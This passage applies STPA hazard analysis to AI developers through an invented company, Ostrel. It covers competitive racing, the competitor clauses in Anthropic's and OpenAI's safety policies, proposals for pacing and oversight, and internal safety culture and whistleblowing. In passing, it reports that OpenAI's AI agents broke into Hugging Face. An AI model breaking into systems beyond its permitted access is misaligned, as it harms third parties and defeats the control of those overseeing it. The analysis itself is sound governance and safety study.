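Now suppose Ostrel's investors set no conditions. They paid a high price for their shares, and the chief executive knows that the price is justified only if sales double every year. Nobody has asked for an early launch, but the chief executive brings launches forward anyway. Nobody issued the expectation of growth on a particular date, and nobody could withdraw it by amending a document. The analyst can record it as part of the chief executive's control algorithm, or write entries about the chief executive's launch decisions. In either case, the resulting constraint applies to the chief executive and does not reduce the pressure to grow.

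A future share sale is harder to classify. Say Ostrel's staff own shares they hope to sell once the company lists on a stock exchange. Granting the shares was a control action, but the board did it years ago, and their value now depends on what buyers will pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the release lead's shares are worth $4 million on paper and that a delayed launch would lower their value by 3%, or $120,000. With the same 40% chance of a delay, reporting the filter fault costs the lead an expected $48,000 on top of the $36,000 from the bonus. If the board abolished the bonus, more than half of the combined cost would remain. One advantage of shares over a date bonus is that a serious accident would lower their price too, which gives the lead some reason for caution, at least until the lead sells them.

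The analysis may omit even an investor who sets an explicit condition, because Ostrel does not control its investors and the analyst may therefore place them outside the system boundary in the first step. However, Leveson says that a safety control structure may need to include outside groups "such as the courts, insurance companies, user groups, etc.", which could include investors, although she does not name them.

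If the analysis leaves investors out, the analyst can still examine the board's decision to take their money: "The board accepts a funding condition that sets a launch date before the safety lead has estimated how long testing will take [H-1]." The matching constraint is that the board must refuse such terms, which a board with several offers could do but a board with three months of cash left probably could not. In the second case, the analyst would have to look for a decision that someone could have made differently, such as how much cash the company kept in reserve a year earlier.

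## Competition between developers

Unlike SoftBank's funding condition, a race between AI developers has no author, amount or deadline. Ostrel and its rival each choose their own launch date, but nobody decides that the two companies should race, so analysts have no such decision to examine in the third step of STPA. Nobody has a safety goal for the race as a whole. Treating the rival as part of the surroundings, as engineers treat the wind around a nuclear plant, would miss that the rival responds to what Ostrel does. Each company's launch is part of the other's surroundings, so each company adds to a pressure that it regards as coming from outside.

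### Two companies that keep their own rules

This can go wrong without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose Ostrel and the rival can each test a new model for eight weeks or for four. A model tested for eight weeks has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in its first year, and one tested for four weeks has a 4% chance. Both companies forbid a release when the chance exceeds 5%.

The market is worth $200 million in profit. The companies share it equally if they test for the same length of time. If only one cuts its testing, it launches first and takes $140 million. An accident at either company costs each of them $250 million, because customers and regulators turn against the whole industry. The table gives expected profits in millions of dollars, with Ostrel's first.

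| | Rival tests for eight weeks | Rival tests for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrel tests for eight weeks | 95 and 95 | 48 and 128 |
| Ostrel tests for four weeks | 128 and 48 | 80 and 80 |

If both companies test for eight weeks, each earns $100 million minus a 2% chance of losing $250 million, an expected $95 million. Ostrel does better with four weeks of testing whatever the rival does. It expects $128 million instead of $95 million if the rival tests for eight weeks, and $80 million instead of $48 million if the rival tests for four. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut their testing and expect $80 million each instead of $95 million. The chance of an accident at one company or the other rises from 2% to almost 8%.

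An analyst at Ostrel would look for an unsafe control action such as "The chief executive releases a model when its chance of causing a serious accident exceeds 5% [H-1]". Ostrel's model has a 4% chance, so releasing it is not an unsafe control action under Ostrel's own rule, and the same is true at the rival. Ostrel could lower its limit to 2%, but if the rival kept the old limit, Ostrel's profit would fall to $48 million and the chance of an accident somewhere would still be about 5%.

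### The rival in the developer's process model

An STPA analysis can represent competition by including the rival's progress as a variable in a controller's process model. Ostrel's chief executive, for example, may act on beliefs about how far behind the rival is and how good its safeguards are. Two real developers have published policies in which safety decisions depend on such beliefs.

Anthropic used to have a simpler rule. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February, makes delay depend partly on competitors. Written as a rule, its main clause is:

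- **If** Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, **and** there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, **then** delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **End** the delay if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

"Highly capable" means, roughly, able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields such as weapons or AI. The clause is unusually useful for STPA because it specifies the belief that ends the control action. The duty to delay begins only with clear evidence of a lead and ends when the company stops believing it has one, so uncertainty about rivals counts against delay at both points. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

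Another clause covers the case where all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it could. Neither clause requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is what people usually mean by a dangerous race. In that case, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other companies' models, it must explain how it compares with them, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

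OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a clause about a rival's safeguards instead of its speed:

- **If** another developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, **and** OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, **then** OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability.
- **Only if** the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

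"High" and "Critical" are the framework's two danger thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that one criticism of the framework centred on this clause. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Now suppose Ostrel copies both rules. Anthropic's rule leads to this entry, of the type "stopped too soon":

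"The chief executive ends a delay when the safeguards do not yet contain the model's dangerous capabilities [H-1]."

The chief executive might end a delay because of a wrong belief about the rival. The rival announces that its new model has matched Ostrel's score on a well-known benchmark, and the chief executive concludes that Ostrel has lost its lead. In fact the rival has trained its model to do well on that benchmark and is nine months behind in everything else. Ostrel's researchers suspect this, but nobody asks them, because the company's process for tracking competitors consists of one person reading announcements. STPA thus traces part of the competitive pressure to a problem that Ostrel can fix, and the resulting constraint is that the chief executive must not end a delay on the basis of a rival's own claims.

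Ostrel's rule would also end the delay if the chief executive were right that the rival had caught up. The safeguards would be just as inadequate, and the entry in the table would still describe what happened. Better information would prevent only a release based on a mistake about the rival. If the rival has caught up, the rule itself causes the release.

Anthropic could answer that H-1 is too narrow because it covers only Ostrel's customers. Anthropic's case for its new policy is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. If the analyst had defined the hazard as dangerous models being available from anyone, ending the delay might be safer. This is a serious argument, but STPA can't settle it, because the analyst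 chooses the hazard in the first step, and judging whether a pause would make the world less safe requires estimating what the other companies would do.

Commentators also disagree about how the change affects rivals' beliefs. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author had pushed for the change, adds that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promise and that abandoning it makes future coordination between developers harder. A pledge to pause gives rivals information about how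 a company will behave, so dropping it also changes their process models, an effect that an analysis of Anthropic alone would probably miss.

OpenAI's rule can fail if a company underestimates a rival's safeguards. The entry might be "The chief executive lowers the required safeguards when the lower level would not contain the model's dangerous capabilities [H-1]". The rival has published nothing about its protections, so Ostrel assumes that it has few. The rival may then make the same mistake about Ostrel. Suppose each company's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 dangerous requests, and each company underestimates the other's figure by 10 and sets its own 2 above that estimate. Ostrel goes down to 82, then the rival to 74, then Ostrel to 66, while each believes that it is the stricter company. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this if somebody assesses the whole decline and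 not just the latest step.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

The usual STPA remedy for a false belief is better feedback, but this could make a race between AI developers more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to model a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. They found that the danger can increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

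In their model there are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

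Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up holds back only if

*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

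The leader therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if the ratio exceeds 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2. Extra teams increase the risk because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, none can tell whether it is narrowly ahead or narrowly behind. Each then chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), again with a maximum of 1. For *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

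| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Between these extremes, a team may know its own capability but not the others'. This is also more dangerous than complete ignorance. Telling such teams each other's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, sharing this information lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. When skill matters more relative to safety cuts (a higher *μ*), it can raise the chance.

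Ostrel concludes that the content of the feedback matters. A channel through which the chief executive learns exactly how close the rival is would correct the mistake in the benchmark scenario, but it might also convince a company with a slim lead that it doesn't have time for eight weeks of testing. Reliable information about rivals' safeguards, which the model doesn't cover, could reassure a company that it can keep its own. A single recommendation to "improve feedback about competitors" would combine two channels that might have opposite effects.

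The model makes strong assumptions. It has one race with one prize, whereas real developers launch AI models every few months and can learn from small accidents. It has no regulators, and its teams cannot make agreements. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, which leaves out any commercial benefit from being careful.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that benefit is substantial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" and writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that the strategy works best for a leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence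 is his own experience at a company that benefits from the story. In the payoff table, the benefit would appear as extra profit for a company that tests for eight weeks. If that extra profit were more than $33 million, both companies would test in full.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing towards superintelligence so that it can set a good example also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. If the "top" in question is still not safe enough, that is a poor bargain. Criticism of the race framing is older than this exchange. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that the language of a race carries risks of its own, apart from those of an actual race. At Ostrel, such language could become part of the chief executive's process model, leading them to see a competitor's routine update as a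 move that demands an answer.

### The race as a worst-case condition

STPA works from worst cases, so an analyst can assume that a strong rival with poor safeguards is always about to launch, instead of estimating the rival's progress. The analyst can then check which of Ostrel's controls would still work.

This can reveal weaknesses unrelated to false beliefs. For example, Ostrel's testers might share computers with the team training the next model, and the training team might get priority whenever a competitor launches something. Or the chief executive might be able to shorten a test period alone but need the board's consent to lengthen one. Ostrel could give the testers their own computers and require the board's consent to shorten a test period as well, without knowing what the rival is doing.

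Under the same assumption, that a rival with weak safeguards is always close behind, Anthropic's two delay clauses never apply. OpenAI's competitor clause could allow the company to lower its safeguards to any level above the rival's, and the main remaining protection would be the condition about overall risk. Both companies might reply that they wrote the clauses for this situation, but an auditor should still know that the clauses give less protection as competition gets stronger.

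Treating the race as a worst case does not settle whether a company could realistically resist the pressure to race. Anthropic provided some evidence in November 2026, when it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

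Competitors had not stopped releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary and not a strong source, counted four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also quoted Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), so investors did not punish the delay that day.

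A developer can slow down while a rival keeps launching, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic was one of the strongest companies in the industry at the time, so it is much less clear that every developer could. A company in Ostrel's position might slow down and end up with the $48 million outcome in the table.

The worst-case approach also gives an analyst no reason to ask how Ostrel's own launch affects the rival, because it assumes that the rival will launch whatever happens. Ostrel's early release could lead the rival to cut its tests, and no row in Ostrel's analysis would record that.

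### The missing controller

To capture how each company affects the other, the analyst has to draw both on the same level of one diagram and can then look for a controller above them. In the payoff example, the requirement that matters is that the combined chance of a serious accident stays below 5%. An analyst who follows the handbook's procedure for organizations and traces this requirement to the people responsible for it finds nobody. The finding is that the controller is missing, which explains how the risk reached 8% even though neither company held a false belief or broke a rule.

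An analyst working for Ostrel can report this finding to the board, but the board cannot regulate the rival. It can at most support the creation of a controller, or offer to accept one.

In the payoff table, cutting the tests gains a company about $33 million whatever the other does. If the controller reliably fined companies more than that for cutting tests, eight weeks of testing would be the better choice for both. If it detected only half of the cases, the fine would have to exceed about $66 million. Greater authority can partly make up for poor feedback, but no fine works if the controller never detects the cuts.

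Several proposals would fill at least part of the empty box. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* describes an early one. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers pause too once they hear about it. They resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The scheme addresses the race directly because the company that finds the problem doesn't fall behind by stopping. Its versions range from voluntary pausing under public pressure to a legal duty, so the controller could be anything from public opinion to a government.

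In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the letter called for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI also issued a statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying the company believed that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

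In September, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would eventually seek agreement with authoritarian states.

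The evaluators would provide feedback but have no authority. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had such access at Anthropic from mid-October. Unlike bank supervisors, they have no regulator to back them. The White House accord of the same autumn also leaves the checking to arrangements within each company.

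In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes legislation that would give the government more authority over AI developers. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the legislation would include risk assessments before training, independent tests, a government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research.

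| Proposal | Authority over developers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Public pressure, an agreement or the law, depending on the version | Capability tests, with notice to other developers |
| Open letter, July 2026 | The same rules for every company at the same time | Tools to verify a slowdown |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | None | Ongoing access like an employee's |
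| Coordination among democracies, September 2026 | Common standards, with government support where the law requires it | Embedded evaluators |
| Legislation, November 2026 | Power to block models and impose waiting periods | Risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators |

OpenAI has called for a similar requirement, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. This would correct the incentives in the payoff table if someone can enforce it.

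Companies may not be free to create the controller themselves. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and Alaga and Schuett raise the problem of competition law. A court could see an agreement between rivals to launch more slowly as similar to a cartel.

The US and Chinese governments resisted the proposal in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, but that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leadership dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without both governments' support, a controller might have authority over only some developers, which could leave those developers in the position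 of the company that tests for eight weeks while its rival tests for four.

Other critics accept that the industry needs a controller but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that established companies would write the rules. An analyst can examine this objection with STPA, because a new controller gets its own entries in the table. One might be "The agency ends a waiting period when the evaluators have not finished studying the model [H-1]". The analyst would then look at who appoints the agency's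 head and where its staff hope to work next.

Some lawmakers think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei, however, considers stopping or pausing development neither feasible nor desirable. A ban would still need a controller with authority over every developer and a way to detect violations.

At the end of November 2026, Amodei's legislation was still an outline. Punto Informatico suggested that a law might have a better chance in the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, but noted that Trump could veto it.

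## Culture, norms and informal communication

A controller with authority over every AI developer would still depend on what people inside the companies were willing to report. Staff at Ostrel disapprove of colleagues who raise doubts late in a project, and a regulator can't abolish that cultural norm by order. The STPA handbook covers culture mainly in the early stages of its procedure for organizations.

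### Whether anyone can issue a culture

Leveson and Thomas follow the organizational scholar Edgar Schein in defining culture as the shared values and deep assumptions on which a group bases its decisions. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, prefers a definition in which shared values and beliefs interact with an organization's structures and control systems to produce norms of behaviour. Reason's definition is more useful to an analyst because, if the control structure helps produce the norms, changing the structure might change them.

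Reason also describes a dispute among social scientists about organizational culture. Managers and consultants tend to think that an organization has a culture, which management can change by introducing new practices, while academics tend to think that an organization is its culture, which emerges from the values and beliefs of all its members. Reason sides with the managers. He quotes the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who thought that managers could influence a company's practices fairly predictably, but that the shared values of adults change "not according to someone's master plan".

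Neither view makes culture a control action. If Ostrel has a culture, the control actions are the practices the chief executive introduces, such as a rule that every final review begins with the testers' objections. The culture is part of the process under control, and the chief executive needs feedback about its state. If Ostrel is its culture, the chief executive shares everyone else's assumptions, and an arrow labelled "culture" in the diagram would have no sender. The analyst would have to record the assumptions inside every controller instead. Shared assumptions matter for safety because a second controller is a useful check only if it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. If the safety lead, the chief executive and the board all assume that a model of this size must be harmless, their three approvals protect customers little better than one would.

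Reporting schemes in aviation give the managers' view some support. In the United States, pilots can report their own errors to a scheme run by NASA. The aviation regulator, a separate agency, waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. Reports rose from about 400 a month initially to more than 2,000. British Airways promised not to discipline pilots over incidents they reported, except in rare circumstances, and the filing rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports it classed as severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reason offers no comparison group for either scheme, so other changes may have contributed. But the promises and waivers were rules that somebody issued and could withdraw, so an analyst can treat them as control actions.

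Reason's evidence that culture explains accident rates is weaker. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines. Reason attributes most of the variation to safety culture, because airlines fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He infers this by discounting other explanations, without measuring any airline's culture.

### From an interview answer to a requirement

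The table follows one complaint at Ostrel through the five stages of that procedure.

| Stage | What the analysts produce | The complaint at Ostrel |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the problem | A list of what needs fixing, mostly from interviews | Testers tell an interviewer that bad news reaches the safety lead late |
| Identify the existing and required culture | Principles that leaders and engineers accept | Ostrel wants to hear bad news while it can still act on it |
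| Write requirements | "Shall" statements that put the principles into effect | Testers shall report every open fault directly to the safety lead |
| Model and analyse the control structure | Responsibilities, weaknesses and possible causes | Testers report only to the release lead |
| Redesign | New responsibilities, channels and checks | Testers get a direct line, and the board checks whether they use it |

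In the second stage, the analysts explain to staff what they mean by culture and ask what needs to change. The handbook's sample answers include less focus on schedule, not being afraid to ask for help, and not shooting the messenger. The analysts restate the answers as principles, for example that clear and timely communication is essential to engineering goals. Leveson and Thomas regard such a list as a starting point that needs to be edited and then accepted by the leadership and the engineers.

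By the fourth stage, the analysts are using the desired culture as a standard for judging the control structure, though they never draw culture as an arrow in it. Culture can also be a possible cause of poor risk management. When it is unclear why a company manages risk badly, Leveson and Thomas suggest using STPA to list the possible explanations. Their list includes "a culture that emphasizes positivity and not potential risks", along with poor training and pressure from managers to downgrade risks on important projects. A further study might then find which of these causes apply to that company.

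The main benefit of describing culture as specific practices is that an outsider can check them. An auditor can find out whether testers have a direct line to the safety lead, for example, while "Staff should feel able to speak up" doesn't assign anyone a task. The company also doesn't have to decide whether culture is something it has or something it is before changing a practice and seeing whether people behave differently.

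However, requirements written in response to a complaint can fail to address it. "Don't shoot the messenger" is about punishment, but none of the handbook's sample requirements forbids punishing an engineer who brings bad news. They create channels for raising risks and reward honest project reviews. They are only examples, and an analyst could easily add the missing rule. Without it, a company could meet every requirement on the list and still have a channel that staff are afraid to use.

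The procedure also depends heavily on the interviews. Staff who hide their doubts from managers may also hide them from an interviewer the managers hired. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, Harrington (2025) points out that employees who expect punishment for departing from procedure will conceal their workarounds, even when they need the workarounds to meet management's targets. Harrington also notes that people have difficulty telling their assumptions from facts, and that a whole industry can share a mistaken assumption. Candid interviewees still cannot report an assumption they have never noticed. Recent recruits and former employees might be better at spotting one.

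The principles need the leaders' acceptance, which in effect gives a veto to the people whose behaviour the staff may be complaining about. A staff survey would be quicker than interviews, but Leveson lists surveys of employees' beliefs among the general warning signs that companies have tried without much success.

### Three places in the control loop

Once analysts know about a norm, they can look for its effect on particular decisions. Harrington's thesis provides 113 templates for loss scenarios that involve people, under headings such as goals, feedback and relationships between controllers. The effects of culture fall under several of these. At Ostrel, culture could lead in three ways to the same unsafe control action, a release that the safety lead should have blocked.

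One way culture enters the analysis is through the process model, because culture affects what people accept as evidence of danger. Ostrel's engineers trust benchmark scores and regard a single strange conversation with a model as an anecdote. A tester reports that the new model gave her working advice on disabling a water plant's alarms. The safety lead reads the report but still believes the model is below the danger threshold, because the benchmark score hasn't changed. A better reporting channel wouldn't help, because the report arrived. Ostrel needs a rule about how much evidence is enough to reopen a test. Leveson describes a similar belief in oil drilling, where many people accepted that blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency, never failed, even though ineffective ones had already contributed to several serious accidents.

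Culture can also affect the control algorithm by changing what people are willing to trade off. Suppose the safety lead believes the tester. People at Ostrel admire anyone who finds a way to launch, so the safety lead compromises and allows the release on the promise of a repair within a week, even though nobody has offered them money to do so. Harrington observes that people will change their decisions to preserve a relationship, especially one that affects their work. The company could decide in advance which faults always block a release, so that the safety lead doesn't have to weigh each one in front of disappointed colleagues.

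The third way is through missing feedback, when the tester never sends the report. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School discussed such silences at a 2024 workshop. The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) reports that the barriers she listed were oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent and fear of seeming negative. Harrington's templates include fear of discipline, and also the possibility that people don't think a report is the best use of their time. A shorter form might help testers who are short of time, but it wouldn't help those who are afraid to report.

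### Hints, back channels and lobbying

Informal communication is easier to draw than culture because it has a sender and a receiver, but finding it is harder than drawing it. In the handbook's sample diagram of an engineering company, four controllers on the same level coordinate projects though no one is responsible for the coordination, which Leveson and Thomas mention as a weakness. In a real company, much of that coordination would presumably happen in conversations that don't appear on any chart.

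Some informal messages override written orders. Ostrel's policy tells the safety lead to block unsafe models, but at company meetings the chief executive praises only the teams that launch on time. Harrington describes how mixed signals like these lead employees to guess what their superiors really want, and to take more risks if they decide that it isn't safety. The analyst can draw two arrows from the chief executive to the safety lead, a solid one for the policy and a dashed one for the hints, and ask which the safety lead would follow when they conflict. The analyst can also write a separate entry for the dashed arrow: "The chief executive praises only punctual teams when the safety lead is considering a block [H-1]." A ban on hints would be hard to enforce, so a constraint on the safety lead may work better. If the safety lead may lift a block only on a written instruction that gives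 reasons, the chief executive has to put the hint in writing or drop it.

Back channels can supply feedback that the formal structure lacks. Ostrel's testers report through the release lead, whose bonus depends on the launch date, so one tester sends the safety lead private messages about faults. The analyst should draw these messages as a feedback arrow and ask what the safety lead would know without them. The arrangement may end when either person changes jobs. The company may also find out and stop it, which the analyst can record as an unsafe control action: "The chief executive forbids private messages about faults when no formal channel carries the same information [H-1]."

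OpenAI faced a dispute over such a channel in autumn 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages to talk to that person. Korbak said the company had told him he had used "unsanctioned channels". Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he also said talking to the evaluation group METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how the company's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni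 denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and disappearing messages make it harder for anyone to check. An analyst can still take seriously both the worry that a private channel may leak secrets and the worry that closing it may cut off information somebody needs. Formal access for outside evaluators would not necessarily replace a private channel. Hindustan Times reports that under Anthropic's agreement with METR, employees are told to share information, except for some categories, including model architectures, that are excluded because of the risk of leaks. The three OpenAI researchers said they had been raising concerns about new architectures that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. If a developer adopted such an architecture, an exclusion like Anthropic's could keep outside evaluators from learning about it through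 the approved channel.

A regulated company's lobbying runs upward in the control structure, as feedback does, but its purpose is to change what the regulator does. Ostrel could almost count as the regulator's controller under the four conditions for control, since it has a goal, a means of influence, beliefs about how the regulator behaves, and a view of the outcome, and lacks only authority. The analyst can draw one upward arrow for test results and another for lobbying, then ask what the lobbying would change. It might alter the regulator's beliefs or priorities or, if it goes through legislators, the regulator's powers and so the control structure itself.

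Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticizes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic quietly circulated. Under the leaked text, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary proved to one federal court that there was an imminent risk and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and renewing it would require proving the whole case again. States would lose the power to require published safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports.

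These terms fit the STPA categories closely. Waiting for proof of an imminent risk could make the order come too late, the expiry date could end it too soon, and the limits on states would remove feedback. Wiblin argues against the bill but acknowledges that the government would keep other tools such as export controls. STPA also gives a reason for some court review, since a halt can itself be unsafe if it stops a developer from repairing a safeguard.

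Amodei publicly supports a government power to block unsafe models, but an analyst who read only his public proposal would not learn the conditions in the draft. The campaigner Shaunna Thomas alleges a similar gap at OpenAI. In Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, she says the company advocates safety measures in public and lobbies against them in private, a claim that an outsider would find hard to check.

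Analysts need to interview people about informal communication, and questions about particular events probably work better than general ones. They could ask the safety lead who first told them that a launch date had moved, and ask a tester whom they would tell if a test result looked wrong. To learn about lobbying, they should interview both the regulator's staff and the company's, because either side may prefer not to mention it.

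### Speaking up at AI developers

Much of the public evidence on whether staff at AI developers can raise doubts is about OpenAI. In 2024 the news site Vox found that the company had made departing employees sign a strict non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. According to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that recent exit documents no longer contained it. Jacob Hilton, a former employee quoted in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, said that under the agreements staff signed on joining, they could also lose their shares if the company fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. An analyst could enter terms like these in the table of unsafe control actions, as they could a bonus.

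In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who voiced safety concerns, to support anonymous reporting, to drop agreements that prevent criticism, and to allow a culture of open criticism. A company can grant the first three requests by issuing rules. It can also permit open criticism, but it can't make staff believe that criticism is safe.

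When TechTarget published *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, lawyers disagreed about how far the law protected staff who warned of such risks. Attorney Stephen Kohn argued in the article that an exception recognized in about 45 states should cover a developer with a valid concern about catastrophe, even if no one had broken a law. Law professor Geoffrey Rapp thought federal law offered little protection unless the concern fell under an existing statute, such as one on securities fraud.

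OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024. When Anthropic was about to publish its own in late 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's for being general and offering few specific protections. Reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Most staff had no fixed employment term, and dismissal could cost them large future payouts. The aviation schemes, unlike OpenAI's policy, kept the people who collected reports apart from those who could punish the reporter, a separation that Reason considers important for trust.

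Some OpenAI employees criticized the company openly in 2026. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, includes a post Korbak wrote before his dismissal, saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. But signing a letter with more than a thousand others is easier than telling a manager that an imminent launch should be delayed, so the signatures are weak evidence that staff would raise such an objection.

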